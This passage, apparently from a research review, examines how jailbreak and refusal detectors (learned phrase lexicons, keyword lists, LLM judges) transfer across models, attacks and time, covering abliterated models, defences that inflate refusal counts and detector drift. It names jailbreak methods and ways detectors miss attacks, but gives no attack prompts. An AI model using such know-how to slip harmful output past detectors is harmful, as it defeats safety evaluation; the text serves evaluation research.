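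The lexicon learned from distilgpt2 did better on Gemma than the one learned from Gemma itself. If this isn't chance, the likely reason is that distilgpt2 provided more training data. It produced 16 successes, while any split of Gemma's answers leaves at most three for training.

The paper also suggests that transfer is better in one direction than in the other because models with weak safety training produce explicit cues that carry over to other models, while safer models provide little material for building a lexicon. The results for distilgpt2 fit this explanation, since its lexicon scored between 0.62 and 0.82 on the other models. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma do not fit it, because Qwen produced more harmful answers than Gemma, yet transfer from Qwen to Gemma was worse (0.52) than from Gemma to Qwen (0.60). With so few successes, that difference may be due to chance.

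Even a fair AUROC is of limited use when successes are this rare. The lexicon trained and tested on Gemma had an average precision of 0.051 over all thresholds, compared with about 0.02 for random flagging. On average, about 19 in 20 of its alarms were false.

### What the lexicon had learned

The phrases with the largest weights help show what could transfer. The strongest signs of success included "start by", "the following", "here are" and "you should". Of the top 50, 32% were procedural phrases like these, and none named a kind of harm. The signs of failure included "can not" and "unfortunately", but also "therefore", "thus", "conclusion" and "references", so essay-like prose counted as a sign of safety. Another heavily weighted entry, "url_0", seems to be left over from preparing the text.

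Procedural phrases are a reasonable basis for transfer because they aren't specific to any one developer's models, but they indicate a helpful format rather than harm. In one of the paper's examples, the model declines to help with a threatening message and then adds "here are some resources", and the lexicon counts this refusal as a successful attack. A model that refuses politely and suggests alternatives will trigger more of these false positives than a model that refuses in one line, so the false positive rate can change even if the new model is just as safe.

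The labels may also have favoured procedural phrases. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with two rules, one for refusals and one for harmful or "instruction-like" content. If instruction-like text counts as harmful, the lexicon will favour phrases typical of instructions. At least one label looks doubtful. The paper's example of a correct, confident detection tells the reader to list steps for counterfeiting money, which sounds more like the request repeated than an answer to it.

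However, procedural phrases such as "start by" and "here are" can't account for most of the successes. The researchers found at least one such phrase in only 3 of distilgpt2's 16 successful answers and 1 of Gemma's 4. The lexicon must have ranked the other successes by different entries, perhaps by the absence of phrases that signal failure. Those include refusal phrases, which vary a good deal between models.

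### Refusal wording in different model families

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models from five families. They wanted a quick way to estimate whether a model was about to refuse, and noticed that each model begins most of its refusals with one of a few phrases.

| Model family | Usual opening of a refusal |
|---|---|
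| Qwen | "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" |
| Yi | "I'm sorry" |
| Gemma | "I cannot" |
| Llama 2 | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 | "I cannot" |

A lexicon learned only from Yi would probably miss many of Gemma's refusals. Adding Gemma to the training data would fix this for Llama 2 and Llama 3 as well, but adding a second Yi model probably would not. For refusals, the number of model families in the training data is likely to matter more than the number of models.

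Arditi and colleagues estimated the chance of a refusal using only the probability of the response's first token (a word or piece of a word). For Gemma this token was "I", which also opens many refusals by Llama and Qwen. "I" might therefore help detect refusals in all three families, but a cover letter or a diary entry can also start with it.

Wording also changes between generations of the same model family. Llama's usual refusal went from "I cannot" in Llama 3 to "I can't" in Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later. The 0.95 figure between two sizes of Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence about the next generation of Qwen.

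#### When only one model refuses

An average over models can be misleading when some of them hardly refuse at all. The bias study by Kashif and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Mistral. In the first of its two datasets, 63 of the filter's 68 matches were real refusals, a precision of 93%, but all 63 came from Llama. The three matches from Gemma and Mistral were all wrong. All the refusals in the second dataset also came from Llama.

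A lexicon trained on these answers could count any wording typical of Llama as a sign of refusal. In the second dataset, Llama refused 91 of 120 prompts and the other two models refused none of 240. A program that detected only Llama's style would have an AUROC of 0.95 on the pooled answers but 0.5 on Llama's answers alone.

The same phrase can also mean different things in different models. In the first dataset, when Llama answered rather than refused, it opened 25 of its 57 answers with a reminder that it was an AI. Gemma and Mistral did this in 11 of 240 answers. A list that treats such reminders as refusals could therefore misclassify up to 44% of Llama's answers, but under 5% of the other models'.

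#### When no model refuses

A base model, which has had no chat or safety training, is the extreme case. The base model in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* produces no standard refusals, so a refusal list would give it an attack success rate of 100% even if it wrote nonsense.

distilgpt2 is also a poor source for learning refusals, because it is a base model without safety training and its failed answers probably contain few real ones. Its lexicon's score of 0.82 on Gemma is therefore surprising, since many of Gemma's failures were presumably refusals. Either the phrases that signal success carried over unusually well, or the four Gemma successes happened to suit this lexicon.

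### How a list can rank models well and misstate each one

The refusal list that Helm and colleagues used counted far more attacks as successful than GPT-4o-mini did. Across the 79 models judged by both methods, the average attack success rate was 51.3% with the list and 22.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Still, the correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.86.

The average difference per model, ignoring its sign, was 28.8 points, almost exactly the 28.7 points between the two averages. So either very few models shifted in the opposite direction from the rest, or those that did shifted very little.

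Part of the reason is that the two judges use different criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer gave substantive help with the harmful request. The list only detects refusals, so it counts a vague or off-topic answer as a success. The prompts may also contribute, because about a tenth of the full set are harmless requests, which inflate the list's ASR as they did in JailbreakBench. If the prompts that both judges scored have the same mix, harmless requests could explain at most 10 of the 29 points.

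The ranking can survive such large errors because of how they enter the measured rate. If *p* is a model's true ASR, the formula for the measured rate from the section on measurement can be rearranged as

$$m=(1-\text{specificity})+(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,p$$

If the list has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model, the measured rate *m* is a linear function of the true rate *p*. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, *m* = 0.40 + 0.55*p*. The measured rate is then too high whenever the true rate is below 89%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 5.5. The measured rates still rank the models correctly and correlate perfectly with the true rates.

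If the lexicon's specificity differs between models, neighbouring models can swap places in the ranking. The table shows four invented models, first with the same specificity for all and then with a different one for each. Sensitivity is always 0.95.

| Model | True ASR | Measured, specificity 0.60 for all | Model's own specificity | Measured, own specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 43% | 0.90 | 14% |
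| B | 20% | 51% | 0.50 | 59% |
| C | 35% | 59% | 0.65 | 56% |
| D | 60% | 73% | 0.60 | 73% |

In the last column, B appears more vulnerable than C, although its true ASR is 15 points lower. The correlation with the true rates is still 0.86, the same as in the real comparison, because A and D are far enough apart to keep their ranks. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence about how any two models with similar ASRs rank. If the ASRs roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.86 means the two judges rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about one time in six.

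The list's error rate seems to vary between the real models. Claude 3 Haiku had a measured ASR of 12.5%, so the list can't have wrongly counted more than 12.5% of its answers as successes. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are correct, the average share of answers wrongly counted as successes across all 79 models must be at least 28.7%. Subtracting 29 points from every model's ASR would give Claude 3 Haiku a negative rate and leave some other models' rates too high.

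#### Results that don't depend on the model's wording

Some measured rates reflect how a company serves its model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of exactly zero when scored with the list, and most of its responses were brief notices from a content filter. Helm and colleagues count both these blocks and empty answers as refusals. They also capped output at 512 tokens, so a model that used all of them on reasoning before answering might have been counted as refusing.

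The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can matter as much as the choice of model. Across 100 system prompts, Gemma 3 4B's attack success rate, as measured by the list, ranged from 22% to 80%. Some of this variation is probably a real change in safety, and some may come from changes in style, since many of the prompts gave the model a persona, tone or output format. A test on a held-out model should therefore keep the system prompt the same as in training, or treat each system prompt as a separate target.

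### Models edited to refuse less

An edited version of a familiar model is another kind of unseen target. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tests ten open-weight models and 42 abliterated versions of them on the same 972 harmful requests. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove most refusals without further training.

Young scored every answer with a 33-phrase refusal list and with WildGuard, a trained classifier that also labels refusals. The table shows the list's refusal rate minus WildGuard's, in percentage points. A positive figure means the list flagged more answers as refusals than WildGuard did, so it would give a lower ASR.

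| Text that the list reads | Ten unedited models | 42 edited models |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| First 256 tokens | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Whole answer, up to 512 tokens | +2.6 | +8.4 |

(In the middle row, WildGuard also read only the first 256 tokens.)

The average difference is only +0.5 because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. On individual edited models, the two refusal rates differed by 7.0 points on average. The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 models, with the list higher for 14 and lower for 11. In Helm and colleagues' data, by contrast, the list was wrong by a large amount but in a consistent direction. Here the list gets the average right, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often a particular edited model refuses.

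The list's agreement with WildGuard on single answers also fell after editing. Applied to whole answers, the list disagreed with WildGuard on 8% of the unedited models' answers and 28% of the edited models', and kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.39. WildGuard and a second language-model judge had a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models' answers, so the drop isn't simply because those answers are hard for every judge.

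Much of the disagreement comes from long answers. Edited models often comply but add a warning or disclaimer, which the list counts as a refusal. The list's refusal rate was 17.7 points higher than WildGuard's among answers that reached the 512-token limit, but 1.2 points lower among shorter answers. Reading only the first 100 tokens avoids many late disclaimers, which is why the average difference nearly disappears there. A learned lexicon could give a phrase less weight when it comes late in an answer, but ordinary TF-IDF values don't record position.

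The way the models were edited may also have affected the list's accuracy. The editing tool tries many versions of an edit and looks for those that leave few of the 33 phrases in the first 100 tokens of the model's responses. Young expected the edited models to refuse using phrases not on the list, which would make the list undercount refusals. That did not happen on average, but it may have happened for some of the models where the list counted fewer refusals than WildGuard.

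#### Ranking edited models

The edited models also show that a list can rank models well overall but fail on close comparisons. Across the 42 models, the list's counts on the 100 requests used for tuning had a rank correlation of 0.77 with WildGuard's refusal rates on the 972 test requests. Young also compared older and newer releases within each family to see which kept more of its refusals after editing. For one editing method, the list's counts and WildGuard's rates gave opposite orderings in three of the four main pairs. The two measures used different requests, and the tool had tuned the edits on the first set, so the list isn't the only possible cause of the disagreement. But if WildGuard is right, a researcher who relied on the list during tuning would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those three pairs.

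Nobody has labelled these answers by hand, so WildGuard may be wrong in some cases. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and the best judges about 0.81. This suggests that WildGuard is more reliable than keyword matching, but not accurate enough to show whether a difference of a few points is real.

A model that doesn't refuse may still not give harmful help. In the main part of the study, a separate classifier labeled only 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The refusal list would count the other quarter as successful attacks if they contained none of its phrases. WildGuard labels whether the model refused, and GPT-4o-mini labels whether it helped. This difference probably explains why the list can overstate refusals compared with WildGuard and overstate successes compared with GPT-4o-mini.

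### How recent the tested models are

Researchers have tried hand-written lists on fairly recent models. Young's unedited set includes Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, from April and August 2026, and the list agreed reasonably well with WildGuard on that set as a whole. The 82 models in Helm and colleagues' collection include Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. In the study of door-in-the-face requests, the list often missed Opus 5's conversational refusals.

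The learned lexicon has had a much easier test. Luo and Gowda's models are small, and both Qwen models date from 2024. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and refusal wording has changed enough between releases that an older lexicon may not work on them. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers from a new model would be enough to get a usable estimate of the lexicon's false positive rate.

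## Why does a detector fail to transfer, and what can be done about each cause?

A detector can score lower on a held-out slice for reasons that need different repairs. A new threshold may be enough if a new model writes longer answers, but no threshold will help if the new answers are in Spanish and the lexicon is in English. Identifying what changed between the training data and the new data helps to tell such cases apart.

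### Three kinds of shift

Write *x* for a text and *y* for its label, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Let *p<sub>S</sub>* stand for probabilities in the training data and *p<sub>T</sub>* for probabilities in the new slice. The texts shift when

$$p_T(x)\neq p_S(x)$$

A new attack method, subject or language can cause this. The share of positives shifts when

$$p_T(y=1)\neq p_S(y=1)$$

for instance because a new model resists more attacks. The third kind of shift is in what a phrase implies about the label. For a phrase *j*, let *L*(*j*) be its frequency in positives divided by its frequency in negatives. The implication shifts when this ratio changes:

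$$L_T(j)\neq L_S(j),\qquad L(j)=\frac{p(j\mid y=1)}{p(j\mid y=0)}$$

If a fraction π of the texts are positive, the odds that a text containing *j* is positive are

$$\text{odds}(y=1\mid j)=L(j)\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the invented role-play data, "step 1" occurs in 60% of successes and 2% of failures, so its ratio is 30. When half of all answers are successes, an answer with "step 1" is a success 97% of the time. When only 5% are successes, that falls to 61%, although the phrase separates the two groups as well as before. The ratio for "of course" changes with the attack, from 7 under role-play to 0.86 under appeals to authority, where the phrase is weak evidence of failure.

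If only the share of positives changes, a logistic regression's probabilities will be off, but adding the change in the log-odds of that share to every score corrects them. If the share falls from 50% to 5%, this means subtracting 2.9 from every score.

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that the texts and the share of positives can change while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. That is reasonable for a whole prompt, because the same text should get the same label next month. It doesn't follow for a lexicon, which uses only the listed phrases in the text, φ(*x*). For those,

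$$p(y\mid\varphi)=\sum_{x:\,\varphi(x)=\varphi}p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\varphi)$$

New texts change the last factor, so a phrase can change its meaning even if every individual text keeps its label.

Several causes of failure can act at once. The tests below each measure or change one thing.

| Cause | Test that isolates it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Listed phrases are absent | Count the answers that contain none | Relearn with examples from the new slice |
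| Phrases depend on the attack's format or the request's topic | Recalculate the weights without one attack or one subject | Drop the unstable phrases |
| Phrases change their meaning | Compare each phrase's ratio across hand-labelled slices | Use longer phrases, or remove copied text before matching |
| The threshold no longer fits | Compare AUROC with the error rates at the old threshold | Set a threshold for each model |
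| The definition of success differs | Label the same answers under both definitions | Relabel the training data |
| Matching faults | Change one matching rule and rerun the list | Correct the rule |
| Attacks and models change over time | Test on later months | Retrain regularly |

### Listed phrases are absent

Because all answers without a listed phrase get the same score, the lexicon can't rank them against each other. If a share *u*<sub>+</sub> of successes and a share *u*<sub>−</sub> of failures contain no listed phrase, all the pairs formed from those two groups are ties, and

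$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\tfrac12\,u_+u_-$$

With 80% of both groups unmatched, the AUROC can't exceed 0.68, however good the phrases are.

The researcher can calculate the AUROC once on all answers and once on only the answers that contain a listed phrase. If it is high only on the second group, the listed phrases still work, but the list has too few of them for this slice. A ceiling lexicon then shows whether the slice has usable phrases of its own.

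The obvious fix is to add examples from the new slice. Translating foreign-language answers before matching might also work, though there seems to be no published test of this on a jailbreak lexicon. At the least, the detector can return a third verdict, "no evidence", so that it doesn't count an unfamiliar answer as a failed attack.

### Phrases tied to the attack's format or the request's topic

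The retention calculation catches phrases that depend on the attack, such as "as the character", when the researcher leaves out one attack at a time. It catches words that depend on the request, such as "detective", when the researcher leaves out one category of request. The researcher can also delete the suspect phrase from some answers and score them again. If many verdicts change although the answers still give the same help, the detector depends too much on that phrase.

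Researchers who classify reviews and toxic comments have worked on the same problem. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) compares how important each word is to a classifier on two datasets, and treats the words with the largest differences as likely shortcuts. One of its examples is "bread", unlike "good" and "terrible", which should matter in any collection of reviews. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) takes the words with large logistic regression weights, labels a few by hand as spurious or genuine, and trains a second classifier to sort the rest. One transfer test trains the second classifier on words from film reviews and applies it to words from Kindle reviews.

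*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) objects that both methods need data that is hard to collect, either several datasets for one task or human labels for words. This data is easier to collect for a jailbreak lexicon, because anyone who has collected answers to five attack methods already has five datasets, and one person can sort 300 phrases in an afternoon.

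It is less clear whether removing the phrases would help. Removing unstable features barely improved Fomin's probes, and the same could be true of a lexicon full of overlapping phrases.

### Phrases whose meaning changes

#### A defence that wrote the refusal words itself

A defence can change what a phrase implies by putting it into ordinary answers. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found this in their archived experiments with models that take images as well as text. Eight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families had answered harmless questions under seven settings, which used different defences and combinations of them. One defence added noise to the image. The others put safety instructions before the user's question. One of these, the rationale prompt, told the model to reason step by step about whether the request was safe, including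 whether the text asked for "harmful, illegal, or unethical content".

The hand-written refusal list that scored the answers included the bare words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". A model that followed the instructions might write that a question was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answer it, which counted as a refusal.

The list flagged 7,532 (27%) of the 28,000 answers, which included 500 for each pairing of model and setting. The researchers asked a language model to classify almost all the flagged answers and a tenth of the rest, after setting aside empty answers and a few direct refusals that they counted separately. They estimated about 138 refusals in total, or 0.52%, which means the list flagged about 55 times as many answers as there were refusals.

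The language model classified 7,376 of the flagged answers as ordinary. Of these, 6,648 (90%) came from settings with the rationale prompt, and 96% of those 6,648 repeated the prompt's wording. Other errors were unrelated to the defence. Some models wrote "I cannot determine" to express uncertainty, and one flagged answer contained "I can't believe", copied from a multiple-choice option.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every result wouldn't correct these errors, because their number depends on the defence. The measured difference between a defended model and an undefended one therefore combines a change in the model's behaviour with a change in the keyword list's accuracy.

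With harmful requests, the same fault makes a defence look better than it is. The scoring rule called an answer safe if it contained any refusal word, even if it also contained words from a second list of harm markers. It also counted empty answers as safe. Combining two of the safety instructions raised the safety score in 27 of 32 pairings of model and prompt set, across four sets of harmful prompts. Some of those gains may be real, but the researchers can't check because they no longer have the individual answers.

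The figure of 138 is rough. The judge saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, without the question. It labelled 580 answers twice, and the published agreement rates imply that it called 3 of them refusals both times and 27 of them refusals only once. The estimate is also scaled up from a 10% sample, so each refusal found there adds about ten to it. There are no human labels to check the judge against. Still, the judge's errors could account for a gap this large only if it had missed nearly all the real refusals, and the copied wording explains most of the gap.

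A researcher can check for this fault by sending a model the same harmless questions with and without the defence and seeing which listed phrases become more common with it. Removing text copied from the defence before matching is a plausible fix, but the audit didn't test it. A learned lexicon can have the same fault. If its training answers came from undefended models, "unethical" would probably get a large weight as a sign of refusal.

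#### A harm score that penalises refusals

A score based on a list of harm words can even move in the opposite direction to actual harm. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of protecting Llama 2 against later fine-tuning on harmful examples. One measure was a keyword score that gives an answer ten points for each word it contains from a hand-written list, up to 100.

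The paper's example is a polite refusal that says the information "would be harmful and illegal" and that the model cannot "address" the request. The refusal scores 30 because it matches the keywords "harm", "illegal" and "address". A dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0.

The table shows the average score and the share of refusals on ten harmful requests, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

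| Protection | Harm score before | Harm score after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 26 | 26 | 100% | 30% |
| Booster | 27 | 19 | 100% | 50% |
| Both combined | 24 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

All three models refused far less after the attack, yet none had a higher harm score, because the words used in refusals had disappeared too. Ten requests are too few to rank the protections, and the combined method's refusal rate rose from 20% to 40% in a second run. The fault in the score doesn't depend on the sample size, though. Akram and colleagues instead use OpenAI's moderation score as their main measure of content.

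Learning the weights from labelled answers would probably correct this list, since words typical of refusals would count towards failure. But those weights would be wrong for answers that repeat the rationale prompt. Using longer phrases might distinguish "would be harmful" from "not harmful", though it would require more examples of each phrase.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

When only the threshold is at fault, the simplest repair is a separate threshold for each model, set from failed attacks on that model. If *n* is the number of failures and α the false positive rate the researcher wants, the rate actually achieved will vary with a standard error of about

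$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For α = 5%, this is 5 percentage points with 20 failures and 2 with 100. A threshold set with 20 failures could therefore easily have twice the intended false positive rate.

Separate thresholds also make attack success rates (ASRs) easier to compare. If the false positive rate is 5% on every model, wrongly flagged failures add at most 5 points to any ASR, though the detector's sensitivity still differs between models.

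Sending the new model plain harmful requests with no attack reduces labelling, because a safety-trained model will refuse most of them. However, these refusals may not resemble failed attacks. The translation attack on Vicuna failed mostly because the model produced the request in English, and plain refusals would not show where to set the threshold for such answers. For the same reason, a threshold that suits a model under one attack may not suit it under another.

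### A different definition of success

A detector can seem to fail when its training and test data define refusal differently. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to students in a cyber-defence competition, counts advice to consult a professional as a soft refusal. The labelling rules in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* require an explicit statement that the model won't or can't help, so a lecture, a safer alternative or a list of resources is not enough. A lexicon trained under the first definition and tested under the second would seem to fail on polite deflections.

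Labelling one set of answers under both definitions shows how much of a gap comes from the difference between them. If that difference accounts for most of the gap, the training answers need new labels before anyone edits the phrases.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report the best result for any hand-made list in this field and show how much it depended on the definition. They asked models questions that have no valid answer, such as a division by zero or a line of code that can only raise an error. They then altered the models' internal activations to see whether this made them abstain or answer. They used a list of terms, including "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution", to detect whether the behaviour had changed. In an audit of 4,500 cases, 747 were labelled as a change and 3,749 as no change. The other 4 were changes detected with the list that the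 labels did not support.

That setting was easy for a keyword list in several ways. No one was trying to get around the models' safety training, so the answers contained no role-play, disguises or requests repeated in another language. The questions were about mathematics, code and short passages, where answers that point out the problem tend to use a few standard words. The researchers had also chosen words for each subject. The audit checked mainly for false alarms, and its published counts have no category for abstentions that the list missed. The labels came from a review assisted by a language model, and the first author looked only at uncertain cases.

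Du and Hu later replaced the list with stricter rules. These count an answer as an abstention if it names the error a program would raise, which the list often missed. They exclude answers that give a definite result and then add an irrelevant caveat, and they don't count garbled text as a change in behaviour. On one model's unaltered answers to impossible code questions, the list found 14 abstentions and the new rules found 27.

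In related experiments with four models, 17 of 24 measured effects became smaller, 5 became larger, 1 stayed the same and 1 could no longer be measured. One effect fell from 34 points to 4 because two-thirds of the altered answers were garbled. The near-perfect agreement in the first audit therefore doesn't show how well the list would do under the later rules.

### Matching faults

Some failures come from the program that searches for the phrases. *SLDR* (2026) uses a hand-written list of six strings and counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of them. One is "it is not", which also occurs in "it is not difficult". Another, "it's important to", could introduce a step in a set of harmful instructions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) matches its list only at the start of an answer, which avoids many such errors. But that list includes "no,", a normal way to begin answering a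 yes-or-no question, and the misprint "it'm not sure that it's appropriate", which will almost never match.

Campbell and colleagues compared their hand-written patterns with the majority verdict of three people on 200 answers. The two agreed on 80% of the answers, but the patterns flagged 50% as refusals and the people 35%, which means the patterns wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals. Some of the patterns match warnings such as "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous", which are ordinary phrases in computer security advice. Across all 2,390 answers, the patterns flagged only 12%, so the sample had an unusually large share of flagged answers and its error rates may not hold for the whole collection.

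Short words need special care because they can match inside longer ones. Campbell and colleagues match only whole words when they look for attack vocabulary in prompts, and they replace "powershell" with a placeholder before looking for "shell". Whole-word matching would also stop "harm" from matching "harmless", one of the faults that Akram and colleagues found in their score.

#### How much of the answer to read

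Kashif and colleagues noted where each match occurred in the answer. In one of their datasets, all 54 matches at the start of an answer were real refusals, compared with 9 of the 13 that came later. Checking only the start of each answer would have removed all four false alarms but missed one refusal in seven.

The opening of an answer can also be misleading. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or a longer task, and the harmful content appears only after the first 20 tokens of the answer. The paper's defence creates the opposite problem. It trains models to stop when they recognise partway through that an answer is harmful, so an answer can begin with "Absolutely!" and end in a refusal. Ma and colleagues consider phrase matching at the start of an answer too brittle and use a trained classifier and a large language model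 as judges instead.

A learned lexicon could account for position by giving "I cannot" one weight in the first sentence and another in later sentences. This is a proposal, and it would double the number of phrases to learn.

Matching faults are the easiest failures to investigate. The researcher changes one rule, runs the same list on the same answers, and reads only the answers whose verdict changed. Converting curly apostrophes recovered 20 refusals in one of Kashif and colleagues' datasets, but in the other it added only one match, which was wrong.

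### Change over time

*JailbreaksOverTime* gives the best measurements of how a detector gets worse over time. Its prompt detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, not a keyword detector. The data cover ten months of 2023 and include 19,650 ordinary prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

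The researchers then retrained the detector every week. In one setup, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next detector on those labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the first training set covered a month (at a false positive rate of 0.1%) or a week (at 0.3%).

| Retraining | One month of initial data | One week of initial data |
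|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones with a month of initial data, but not with a week. Retraining monthly instead of weekly left the score at 95.6%, almost the same as no retraining.

Most of the drift in this dataset is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. They used old vote counts from a website that collected jailbreaks to set how often each template appeared. The same templates therefore recur week after week, which helps a detector that retrains on recent prompts.

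Retraining didn't prepare the detector for a new kind of attack. It caught 14% of the successful prompts from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN, neither of which was in its training data. A second system caught 79% and 51%. It takes prompts that have already produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the new answers cover at least five types of harm. The check doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but it requires ten more answers from a model each time.

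A lexicon probably couldn't rely on its own labels for retraining. The nearest comparison in the study is a version that kept the Llama model frozen and trained only a final classification layer, which, like a lexicon, puts weights on features that don't change. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 95.6% after retraining on its own labels, and 99.9% after retraining on human labels. A lexicon also labels an attack harmless if it consists of unfamiliar words, and the next round of training then treats those words as signs of harmless text. Having people label a sample of prompts each week would guard against this.

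### How well tested the repairs are

No published study appears to have applied any of the main fixes to a learned jailbreak lexicon and measured the effect on a held-out attack or model. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of detector.

| Repair | Closest evidence | Status for a learned lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training attacks | Neural prompt classifiers improved after seeing a few examples of the withheld attacks | Proposal |
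| Keeping only phrases with stable weights | Developed for reviews and toxic comments; a similar step hardly helped activation probes | Proposal |
| A threshold for each model | Detectors that read activations had very different error rates on different models | Proposal, on firm statistical grounds |
| A small labelled sample from each new cell | Neural prompt classifiers, as above | Proposal |
| A stronger judge for uncertain cases | Used to audit a hand-written refusal list | Proposal |
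| Whole words, apostrophes and position | Checked on hand-written lists | Should carry over directly |

More varied training data should help most when it adds new attack families. Ma and colleagues trained their defence on each of four indirect attacks in turn, then tested it on one of the four. It blocked between 90.6% and 92.3% of the test attacks, whichever attack it had trained on. Their defence is built into a model and is not a detector, but the result suggests that adding a second attack from the same family may help little. Variety in harmless text matters too, because a lexicon trained without harmless questions about security will flag many of them.

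A small labelled sample is better for checking a lexicon than for finding new phrases. Suppose a researcher labels ten successes and ten failures from a new cell. If a phrase unrelated to the outcome occurs in six of the 20 answers, there is about a 1% chance that all six will fall in the same group. Among 300 such phrases, about three would look like perfect signs of success or failure. The sample can still show whether the existing phrases are associated with the expected outcome, and whether the threshold is badly wrong.

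*Rapid Response* (2024), a benchmark for defences that adapt to new attacks from a few examples, has a design suited to testing transfer. For each of six attack strategies, it provides training prompts, test prompts that use the same strategy, and test prompts that use a modified version. Each set draws on 100 different harmful requests. A lexicon that improved only on the same-strategy test prompts would have learned little beyond that attack's wording.

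Sending doubtful answers to a stronger judge is probably the most useful of these repairs, provided the lexicon's confidence doesn't decide everything. An answer with no listed phrases can get a confident-looking score, so it should go to the judge as well. Some of the remaining answers also need checking, and the multimodal audit shows how. If the judge finds *r* refusals among the flagged answers, and *f* in a random sample of *n* from the *A* unflagged ones, the estimated total is

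$$\hat R=r+\frac{f}{n}A$$

Nutfullin and colleagues needed 9,544 verdicts for 28,000 answers, about a third as many as judging every answer would have required. The unflagged answers were worth checking because 27 of the 31 direct refusals that the researchers counted separately contained none of the listed words.

The judge's verdicts can also serve as new training labels, but retraining shouldn't use only the doubtful cases. When the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* retrained each week on only the half of the data it was least sure of, using its own labels, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 99.8% when it retrained on all the data, and 98.0% when it didn't retrain at all. Better labels might change that result, but including a random sample of the easy cases would take little extra work.
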